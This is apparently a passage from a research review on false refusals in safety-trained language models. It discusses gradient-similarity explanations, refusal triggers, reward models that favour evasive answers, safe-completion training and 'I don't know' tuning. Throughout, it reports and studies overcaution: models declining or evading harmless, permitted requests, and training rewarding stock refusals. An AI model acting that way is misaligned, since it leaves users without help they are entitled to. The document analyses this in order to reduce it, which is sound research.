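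Models trained without refusal examples still developed false refusals. Early in training, they were unsafe and rarely declined harmless XSTest prompts, but they declined more of these prompts as they became safer. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham plotted false refusals against safety at different stages of training and found that models trained with and without refusals lay on the same curve. They concluded that refusal examples do not cause false refusals and that the training method makes little difference to the trade-off between false refusals and safety.

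The experiment shows that a model can become overcautious without refusal examples, although the training data may have included some. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca, in which von Recum and colleagues found at least 120 refusals, so a sample of 20,000 could contain a few dozen. So few refusals, many of them probably unrelated to safety, seem unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

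The claim that all methods share one curve is harder to accept. With 2,048 safety examples, the three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Kim and Kim trained complied with at most 2% of the harmful prompts in each test set, but they answered 18%, 34% and 66% of the harmless prompts. Models with nearly the same safety and such different rates of false refusal cannot lie on the same curve. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham compared their method only with ordinary safe responses, most of which open with a refusal, so they could not have seen how much the wording matters.

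In both experiments, dangerous words occur mostly in prompts that the model learns not to help with. The model can therefore fit the training data by reacting to those words, whether the training rewards a refusal, rewards an explanation or penalises a harmful answer. Bianchi and colleagues likewise suspected that their models refused too much because the training data had too few harmless prompts that look harmful.

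Lu, Sinha and Varakantham tried to correct this by adding their 3,335 generated borderline prompts, with helpful answers. The models became less safe, and when they increased λ to compensate, some answers were no longer in English. They blame the generated text for this damage. The result does not rule out adding borderline prompts with helpful answers, since it comes from an unusual training method and one way of generating the prompts.

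### How much of the effect comes from the refusals themselves

In Kim and Kim's results, averaged over the four models with 2,048 safety examples, those trained on bare refusals declined 70% of the harmless prompts, those trained on refusals with explanations declined 60%, and those trained on explanations alone declined 38%. As a rough estimate, removing the refusal sentence from the explained refusals eliminated just over a third of the false refusals, and replacing bare refusals with explanations eliminated almost half.

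The rest must have other causes, such as the choice of prompts, the large share of safety examples and the strictness of the judge. That fits the finding that false refusals can arise when the training data contains few or no refusals. The estimate applies to small data sets in which safety examples made up two thirds of the mixture, and the proportions could differ in a commercial model.

Even the part of the effect due to the refusal sentence depends little on the sentence's meaning. The share of harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell by 25 points when the training responses to harmful prompts had a refusal before the explanation, and by 20 points when they had "Thank you for asking!" there instead. Most of the drop therefore came from using a fixed opening only in responses to harmful prompts.

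## Why trained refusals extend to harmless requests

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that teaches it to refuse one request also changes how likely it is to refuse others. Three research teams have tried to explain why this affects borderline prompts so strongly. Their explanations overlap a good deal but imply different remedies.

### How one update affects another prompt

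Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt, x, changes its weights, and those changes can also make it more likely to refuse a harmless prompt, x′. The similarity kernel, K(x′, x), measures how strongly training on x affects the model's response to x′. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes the kernel as the network's notion of similarity, which can change during training.

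To see the mathematics, imagine a model that can only refuse or answer. Let p(x) be its probability of refusing x, and let the refusal score s(x) be the logarithm of p(x) / (1 − p(x)). A score of −3 means a refusal probability of about 5%, 0 means 50%, and 3 means about 95%. One gradient descent step of size η, on x paired with a refusal, changes the score of x′ by approximately

Δs(x′) = η × (1 − p(x)) × K(x′, x)

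where the kernel is the dot product of two gradients:

K(x′, x) = ∇s(x′) · ∇s(x)

Each gradient lists how strongly a prompt's score depends on each weight. The dot product multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds the results. It is large if the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to zero if they depend on the weights in unrelated ways.

A harmless training prompt b with a helpful answer lowers the score of x′ by η × p(b) × K(x′, b), which is tiny if the model rarely refuses b. Suppose the model starts with a refusal probability of 1% for every prompt, and the training data contains 1,000 refusals and 20,000 helpful answers. If all prompts were equally similar, the refusals would raise each prompt's score by an amount proportional to 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, while the helpful answers would lower it by an amount proportional to only 20,000 × 0.01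 = 200. The refusal probability would rise for every prompt until the two effects balanced at 4.8%, the share of refusals in the data.

In practice, harmful prompts resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary ones, so the model can learn to treat the two kinds differently. A borderline prompt resembles the harmful ones, so the model may refuse it too if the training data contains few similar prompts with helpful answers.

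A real model chooses among many tokens, so the kernel becomes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this framework to study how training on one response affects others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, derives the general formula step by step:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

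Here π(y | x′) is the probability of the response token y after the prompt x′. G is the gap between the model's prediction for x and the token in the training response, and A adjusts for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. G depends on the wording of the refusal, so refusals with the same opening produce similar gaps and their effects add up. This fits the finding in *Refuse without Refusal* that stock openings increase false refusals.

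### Measuring the similarity between prompts

Lu and colleagues applied this framework to the recipe of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The two larger models then responded safely to 95% and 93% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to 72%. But the models also refused 21% to 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

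During training, the team tracked how likely the smallest model was to begin its response with one of a list of typical refusals. The probability rose and fell together for a harmful prompt about "terminating" people and a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, it reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The simple calculation predicts roughly this pattern, since refusals spread to all prompts before the ordinary answers counteract them. However, 10% may be an overestimate, because the team added up the probabilities of all the listed openings, some of which overlap. In the two larger models, the probability for the hurricane prompt hardly changed.

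Lu and colleagues then estimated the kernel for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts. The full table is too large to compute for such models, so they used only the most likely first tokens and some of the weights. They also divided each value by the prompt's similarity to itself to make the values comparable. The similarity between harmful and borderline prompts was high from the start and stayed about the same throughout training.

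Other work also suggests that fine-tuning changes these similarities little. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model changes the kernel but leaves its directional structure stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that Ren and Sutherland also found the relative influence between examples to be roughly stable. If so, refusals extend to other prompts according to similarities the model learned in pretraining, and refusal training does not teach it to distinguish borderline prompts from harmful ones.

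The measured similarity may be higher than it would be for typical requests, because Lu and colleagues took both the harmful and the borderline prompts from XSTest, which matches harmless prompts with similarly worded harmful ones.

### Separating the prompts before refusal training

If similarity causes false refusals, reducing it before refusal training should prevent some of them. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding a stage of contrastive refinement, which trains a model to represent two groups of prompts differently, in this case 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. At a layer near the middle of the network, the training pulled together the internal representations of prompts from the same group and pushed apart those from different groups, with the strongest push on the pairs hardest to separate. The later layers stayed fixed. The stage took less than a minute,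 compared with about 20 minutes for refusal training.

The similarity between harmful and borderline prompts fell substantially, while the other similarities changed only slightly. The table shows results before and after adding the contrastive stage. It leaves out XSTest because the models had trained on its prompts. PHTest is another set of automatically generated borderline prompts.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | OR-Bench prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered | PHTest prompts answered |
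|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% → 81% | 72% → 83% | 75% → 86% | 75% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% → 94% | 34% → 71% | 87% → 94% | 80% → 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% → 91% | 59% → 85% | 89% → 92% | 85% → 90% |

The models answered more borderline prompts and remained about as safe, as the explanation predicts. However, with the extra stage, Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a language model judge preferred its answers slightly less often than those of the model without the stage. Training the smallest model for five passes instead of three reduced the quality of its responses further.

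This is good evidence that the model's representation of prompts matters, but weaker evidence for the kernel explanation. Training a model to separate harmful from borderline prompts might reduce false refusals under almost any explanation in which the model confuses the two. Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the representations must lower the kernel, but one inequality in the proof is reversed, so the claim depends on the measured fall in the kernel.

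The method also worked less well in a later comparison by Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They applied it to four already alignment-tuned chat models, with a different mix of borderline prompts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning that included borderline examples, the method raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered by 3 to 7 percentage points in three older models and lowered it by 1 point in the newer Qwen3 8B. All four models became less safe. The method may work best on models that have not yet learned to refuse.

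### The refusal margin

Chen and colleagues wanted to know why models refuse borderline prompts even when the training data includes helpful answers to similar ones. They compared the gradient for refusing a borderline prompt with the gradient for answering it.

The refusal margin for a borderline prompt x′ is

m = log p(refusal | x′) − log p(helpful answer | x′)

so a higher margin means a stronger preference for refusing. Let g_refuse and g_answer be the gradients of the training loss for these two responses, and let g_harm be the average gradient of the harmful examples, all of which have refusals as their responses. A small step on the harmful examples changes the margin by approximately

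Δm = η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harm

The margin rises if the gradient from harmful examples is more closely aligned with the gradient for refusing the borderline prompt than with the gradient for answering it. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat. Some of this is expected, because the harmful examples and the refusals of borderline prompts both teach the model to produce refusal text. The more informative finding is that the harmful gradients were also much more similar to the gradients for answering borderline prompts than to those for answering ordinary prompts.

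The harmful gradients also pointed in similar directions, so their effects accumulated. The team used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that accounted for most of the gradients, measured by squared length. To find out whether this was only because refusals share the same wording, they also paired harmless prompts with the same refusals:

| Training examples | Share in the top ten directions | Share after subtracting the group's average gradient |
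|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless prompts with the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| The same harmless prompts with helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals to the same prompts made the gradients much more concentrated. Harmful prompts concentrated them further, so the wording of the refusals is only part of the explanation.

The team then checked the predicted effect on 200 borderline prompts in each of three models, after each of five passes over the training data. For 70% to 84% of the prompts, the push towards refusal within the ten directions was larger than the effect of all other directions. For those prompts, a sufficiently small step on the harmful examples is guaranteed to raise the margin.

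The ten directions contained 82% to 89% of the average harmful gradient, but for a typical prompt their effect on the margin was only about 1.2 times as large as the effect of everything else. The formula was also poor at predicting which prompts would change most. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual change was only 0.24 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. The account therefore explains the direction of the change for most borderline prompts better than its size.

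### Removing the shared directions

Giving harmful examples less weight can weaken the push towards refusal, but it made Llama 2 7B Chat less safe. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight, the share of safe responses to a collection of harmful prompts fell from 98% to 88%. The share of OR-Bench prompts that the model answered rose by only 3 percentage points.

They chose instead to leave the harmful examples alone and change how the model learns from helpful answers to borderline prompts. If g is the gradient from such an answer, their method uses

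g̃ = g − Pg

where P is a projection that keeps only the part of g that lies in the ten refusal directions. Subtracting Pg removes this part.

It may seem odd to remove anything from the gradient of a correct answer. A toy example with only two directions shows why it can help. The first direction is the one shared by refusals, and the second stands for everything else. Suppose a change of (0.9, 0.1) is the best way to make the model more likely to refuse a borderline prompt, and (0.4, 0.5) is the best way to make it more likely to answer. The dot product of a response's direction with the training step gives the change in that response's log-probability, apart from the step size:

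| Training step | Change for refusing | Change for answering | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful prompts: (1, 0) | +0.90 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Answering the borderline prompt: (0.4, 0.5) | +0.41 | +0.41 | 0 |
| The same answer after projection: (0, 0.5) | +0.05 | +0.25 | −0.20 |

Without the projection, training on the correct answer raises the probability of a refusal as much as that of the answer. With the projection, the model learns the answer more slowly, but its preference shifts away from refusing. This benefit depends on the gradients overlapping in a particular way, which they did for 70% to 76% of the borderline prompts the team tested.

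The team fine-tuned each model on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline examples. With the projection, Gemma 7B answered 90% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 81% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 85% of the OKTest prompts, compared with 75%. It remained about as safe. The gains were smaller in Llama 2 7B Chat, where the team also tried removing other sets of ten directions:

| Directions removed | XSTest prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | PHTest prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered |
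|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 66% | 91% | 92% |
| Main directions of harmful examples | 92% | 72% | 90% | 94% |
| Random directions | 85% | 60% | 87% | 88% |
| Main directions of ordinary examples | 80% | 51% | 79% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of directions matters, but their result for random directions is puzzling. Fine-tuning of this kind usually adjusts millions of weights, so ten random directions should contain almost none of the gradient, and removing them should change almost nothing. Yet the share of OR-Bench prompts that the model answered fell by 6 percentage points, as much as it rose when the refusal directions were removed. Until someone explains that drop, the comparison is weak evidence that the refusal directions are special.

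The projection is also an indirect test of the explanation. It leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, so they can still raise the margin, but it stops the helpful answers from adding to the increase. Most of the improvement in the margin came from the borderline examples. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average margin from 0.19 to −0.09, and the projection lowered it only slightly more, to −0.14.

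The full method adds a contrastive objective like that of Lu and colleagues, and the combination worked better than either part alone. Human annotators judged Llama 2 7B Chat's responses to 200 borderline prompts and counted 10% as unwarranted refusals with the full method, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The share of responses that were both helpful and correct rose from 66.5% to 76%.

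Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier at different layers of the same model to tell harmful from borderline prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank the harmful one as more harmful 86% of the time at layer 13, but only 68% of the time at layer 29, near the end of the network. The model therefore has information that could help it avoid some false refusals, but that information is harder to extract from the later layers, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt become confused there.

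### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Xue and colleagues attribute false refusals to the wording of the training prompts. Most harmful requests contain a lot of harmless language. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, includes a polite request for help and language about making a video and promoting a product. When a model is trained to refuse such requests, it can learn to associate all of this harmless language with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

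One of their training prompts asks for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A simple model shows how training on this prompt could lead to a false refusal. Suppose the language model's refusal score starts at −3 and each of five elements in the prompt can add to it: "explain the steps", "break into", "filing cabinet", "steal" and "documents from an office".

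1. The developer trains the model to refuse the prompt. Nothing in this example shows which element makes the request harmful, so training raises the weight of all five equally.

2. Training continues until the prompt's score reaches 3, a refusal probability of 95%. Each element now adds 1.2.

3. A user asks for the steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally. This request contains three of the five elements, so its score is −3 + 3 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the model refuses it 65% of the time.

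4. Another user asks more generally how to obtain documents from an office safely. Only one element is the same, so the score is −1.8 and the refusal probability is 14%.

In this simple model, the similarity kernel is the number of elements two prompts share. Other training data can correct some of the weights. Ordinary instructions often ask a model to "explain the steps" of something, and helpful answers to them would lower the weight of that phrase. But they rarely mention filing cabinets, so the weight of "filing cabinet" would stay high. A helpful answer about opening one's own filing cabinet would lower that weight, and the model would then have to rely more on "break into" and "steal" to keep refusing the harmful prompt.

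To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from their training prompts, keep the harmless elements, and rewrite the results in three versions progressively less similar to the originals. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been modified to refuse very little. With a weight of 0.2 on the refusal examples and 0.8 on the harmless ones, the model refused 71% of both the cleaned-up prompts and the close paraphrases, 64% of the versions that could leave out one element, and 45% of the loosest versions. Before fine-tuning, it had refused 2% to 4% of each.

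The decline supports the explanation, but the 45% refusal rate for the loosest versions suggests that the model had also become more likely to refuse in general. When the training data contained only refusal examples, the model refused every version at least 96% of the time.

Xue and colleagues also compared two sources of harmless training examples, about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 248 examples made from the cleaned-up prompts. The model refused 57% of the general requests in a set called Koala after training with Alpaca, and 21% after training with the 248 matched examples. When the team made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones, the refusal rate rose to between 55% and 60%. But the matched examples made the model somewhat less safe. It complied with 8% of the harmful prompts in one test, compared with 1% after training with Alpaca.

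One result does not fit the trigger explanation well. The model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which share little wording with harmful requests. The model trained with the matched examples refused 1%. Alpaca instructions differ from the harmful prompts in many ways besides harmfulness, such as topic and style, so the model may have learned to answer prompts that look like Alpaca and refuse most others. Matched examples rule out this shortcut because they resemble the harmful prompts in almost everything except the harm.

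The team also found that, in a model's internal representations, the Koala prompts it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ones it answered were. But they detected refusals by keywords alone, which is unreliable for evasive answers.

Other experiments show that individual words can affect refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied eight newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model often refused and replaced one influential word with a harmless-sounding synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. In one model, adding an unrelated sexual or violent term or a slur to harmless prompts raised the refusal rate by 37 points more than adding a neutral word. These experiments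 don't show that harmless phrases such as "filing cabinet" come to trigger refusals. Researchers have also linked refusal in general to a single direction in a model's internal activity.

### What the explanations imply for remedies

In all three explanations, refusal training spreads to a harmless prompt through whatever it has in common with the harmful ones. Lu and colleagues measure this overlap with the kernel. Chen and colleagues use a margin that depends on both the same kernel and the two possible responses. The refusal-trigger explanation describes the overlap in terms of wording.

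How a developer should intervene depends on which explanation is correct. If the main problem is that the model learned similar representations of harmful and harmless requests in pretraining, the developer should change those representations before teaching it to refuse. If the problem is that training on helpful answers also pushes the model towards refusal, the developer should change the training updates. If harmless wording is to blame, better-matched training data may be enough.

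The effect of matched examples may depend on their share of the training data. Lu and colleagues found that adding the 250 XSTest prompts with helpful answers to fine-tuning did little for two of their three models, but these prompts would make up only about 1% of their training data. The 248 matched examples used by Xue and colleagues had a large effect, and they were the only harmless data in that experiment. Chen and colleagues, whose data was 20% borderline examples, also saw a large improvement from ordinary fine-tuning in the older models. Under the count-weighted average, 250 examples can do little against 1,000 refusals if the prompts are about equally similar. None of the teams varied the share of borderline examples while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is untested.

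It is also unclear how much of this applies to large commercial models. The formula for a single small update holds for any model trained by gradient descent, but the similarities between prompts differ from model to model. The three teams used models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and at most 1,000 harmful examples. Commercial developers use far more data and usually train in several stages.

More capable models may be less likely to confuse harmless prompts with harmful ones. Kazdan and colleagues found that gradients depend more on meaning in stronger models, so a harmful prompt and a harmless one that share a few words should produce less similar gradients as models improve. Newer models do seem to refuse less. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3 8B answered 84% of the OR-Bench prompts before any further tuning, while Llama 2 7B Chat answered 26%. But the two models come from different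 developers, so the gap may reflect how each was trained to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single word could still change the refusal rate in all eight newer models they tested.

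## How reward-based training can favour evasive answers

A developer who fine-tunes a model on written examples can count the refusals among them. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own responses during training. If evasive answers score well, a model that rarely gave them at first can end up giving them routinely.

### What the reward reinforces

The raters' preferences and the mix of training prompts together decide which responses a model learns to repeat. A reward model typically gives each response a score r, such that raters prefer response A to response B with probability

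P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

By this formula, a response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 4 points wins 98%.

Suppose raters compare a stock refusal with a helpful answer. For harmful prompts they nearly always prefer the refusal, so it leads by 4 points. For harmless prompts on sensitive subjects they prefer the helpful answer, but less consistently, so it leads by only 1. A model that cannot yet tell the two kinds of prompt apart earns more by refusing both if

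4 × h > 1 × (1 − h)

where h is the share of harmful prompts. This is true whenever h is above one fifth. The model would earn even more by refusing only the harmful prompts, but it would first have to learn the difference.

### Too much harmlessness, too little helpfulness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave the first clear account of this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

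The team concluded that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier than learning to be helpful. Consistent with this, the trained model scored near the top of the range found in the human comparison data on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, but its scores on helpfulness prompts were unremarkable.

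The way the team collected its data made evasive answers even more likely. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. When asking for help, they chose the more helpful response. When trying to provoke harm, they chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. In these attempts to provoke harm, the reward model learned to prefer the response they had not chosen. An empty reply is rarely the more harmful of two, so the reward model usually learned to favour it.

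It also meant that these conversations became more harmful as they went on. Beyond the first exchange, the models could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to respond well, such as by explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called this missing skill "hostage negotiation".

Attempts to provoke harm were also heavily over-sampled. The base data set had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, although harmful requests surely make up far less than half of ordinary use. The team trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of each type. A reward model trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which response raters would find more helpful, so it must usually have preferred the less helpful one. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the balance. Weighting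 the harmlessness data ten times as heavily lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem of evasive answers. The final model still declined to name the most beautiful person, saying it was just an AI assistant with no opinion. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion, then gave a fairly full answer.

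### Rewarding engagement

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) attributes the earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, that assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

Their new method replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with judgements by a language model, guided by 16 written principles. It had two stages:

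1. A model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful prompt, criticised its own answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example, the first answer recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. The rewritten answer called this an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on such rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
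2. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model judged which one fitted a principle better. These judgements, together with human judgements of helpfulness, trained the reward model for reinforcement learning.

The team described the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive", but this was their reading of its responses, not a measured rate. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated it significantly more harmless than the assistant trained on human judgements. But the team had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the ratings reflect both harmlessness and openness.

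Bai and colleagues also trained a model to score harmfulness from 0 to 4 and applied it to responses to 64 harmful prompts. By this measure, the assistant trained on human judgements became steadily less harmful during training, but its harmlessness rating from crowdworkers fell in the later stages. The crowdworkers were probably marking it down because it was becoming more evasive, as Bai and colleagues also suspected.

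The comparison also suggests that the content of the judgements can matter more than the mix of data. Both assistants were trained on the same prompts, slightly more than half of which were attempts to provoke harm. Evasion almost disappeared in the new assistant even though harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of its reward model's data, a larger share than in the earlier project's base data set. However, the new assistant had an advantage because it began reinforcement learning from a model already fine-tuned on rewritten answers, which were rarely evasive.

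Too much training brought stock phrases back in another form. The assistant could become overly harsh, or respond to most harmful prompts by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The judging model tended to be almost certain of its choice when it reasoned step by step first, so the team capped its probabilities at 60%, which also seemed to help. By the formula above, a judgement made with 99% confidence trains the reward model to score two responses 4.6 points apart, and one made with 60% confidence only 0.4 points apart.

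### Scoring the output instead of the decision to refuse

OpenAI later changed what the reward measures. Its earlier safety training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse, which made the model sensitive to how a user worded a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two requests sought the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

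Safe-completion training gives each response two scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safer alternative. Suppose detailed instructions score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1.0. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. However, a response can still earn a higher reward by trading some safety for helpfulness. One that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7, more than the fully safe explanation.

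Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method but differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
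|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

An automated test on about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. In the controlled pair, the new method made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe responses, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose by more than a point for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless ones. The gain for malicious prompts was large partly because a bare refusal automatically scored 1, while a refusal with useful alternatives could score 3. The small gain for harmless prompts is more relevant to false refusals.

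The new method also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

A safe completion can still frustrate a user with a legitimate purpose. When asked the fireworks question that o3 had answered, GPT-5 withheld every figure and offered references to safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed technician might well consider that evasive, even though it is more useful than a refusal that only apologises.

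*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain refusals and suggest safer alternatives. It proposes getting similar responses by adjusting a model's internal activity during text generation, without changing which requests the model declines.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

An unwarranted "I don't know" is evasive too, but reward based on human preferences can also push a model towards guessing. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on human-written questions, including one about how US presidential elections work. The reward model scored a detailed answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

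The best-known remedy uses supervised examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A common variant trains the model to answer "I don't know" to each question it got wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as broadly adopted.

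The method reduced invented answers to questions that have no answer, such as questions about made-up concepts. Across three models and three test sets, the tuned models declined 87% to 99% of these questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models declined only 1% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to decline. However, a model that declined everything would score 100% on this test, so how the model handles questions it can answer also matters.

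Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured this with Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions. For the "I don't know" training, they used one ordinary answer for every four examples of "I don't know":

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Original model, with a prompt allowing "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
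| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |
| "I don't know" training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |

The "I don't know" training eliminated most wrong answers, but the model also stopped giving many correct ones. Ordinary fine-tuning led to a drop in correct answers just over half as large, so the "I don't know" examples cannot account for the whole drop. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the "I don't know" training reduced wrong answers by about 25 percentage points and correct answers by about 10.

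These examples were also over-sampled. The original model got a third of the questions wrong, but four fifths of the training examples taught it to decline. Zhu and colleagues used this ratio in all their "I don't know" training, so their results do not show how much of the loss a smaller share would avoid.

Two other causes have been proposed. First, training can teach the model to answer one question and decline another that the model treats as similar, because it happened to get one right and the other wrong. As with borderline prompts, learning to decline one question affects the other. Second, the model's knowledge can change during fine-tuning while the "I don't know" examples stay the same. In a short trial run on multiple-choice questions, the model's probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the questions on which it had started below 50%. For open questions the figure was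 only 12% to 23%, so this second cause may matter less there.

Their remedy uses "I don't know" only for questions on which the model is wrong, uncertain and not improving. Compared with the standard method, it lowered the share of correct answers in seven of eight tests, although the team presents it as a way to reduce unwarranted "I don't know" answers. It did better on the team's combined score because it also reduced wrong answers. For the general-knowledge questions in the table, avoiding one wrong answer offsets losing about two correct answers in that score.

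How cautious the model becomes also depends on the confidence threshold developers set for treating a question as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) explains that questions below this threshold become "I don't know" examples. A higher threshold produces a more conservative model.

In reward-based training, the penalty for a wrong answer has the same role. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering only if

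p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining to answer. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 4 points, when it is more than 80% sure.

A model may also learn to be cautious only when the prompt instructs it to. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which half of the training prompts instructed the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

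The two kinds of refusal can interfere with each other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching models to decline harmful requests before unknown questions substantially reduced their general ability and correct answers, while the opposite order preserved both.

### Is the training method to blame?

When chatbots refused harmless requests in 2023, many users blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert considers this inaccurate. He thinks the developers' guidelines for the training data, together with the method, set the balance between safety and other abilities. In *Lecture 9*, he adds that the failures mostly reflect an overly cautious period, not the algorithm's potential. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) likewise treats a chatbot's refusal to help kill a Linux process as a specification problem, meaning that the training objective did not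 capture what people wanted.

Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic kept the same settings for reinforcement learning, changed the judgements behind the reward, and got an assistant that engaged with difficult questions. OpenAI kept the amount of safety training constant and got more helpful responses by changing what that training taught and rewarded. Supervised fine-tuning can cause false refusals without reinforcement learning, as in the *Llama 2* experiment that varied the amount of safety data. Reinforcement learning can even reduce them. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* points out that developers can use preference data to make refusals of borderline prompts less likely.

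But Anthropic wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, which is not exactly a request for evasion. It left crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless", and its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Any account of what developers asked for therefore has to include the unintended effects of the way they asked.

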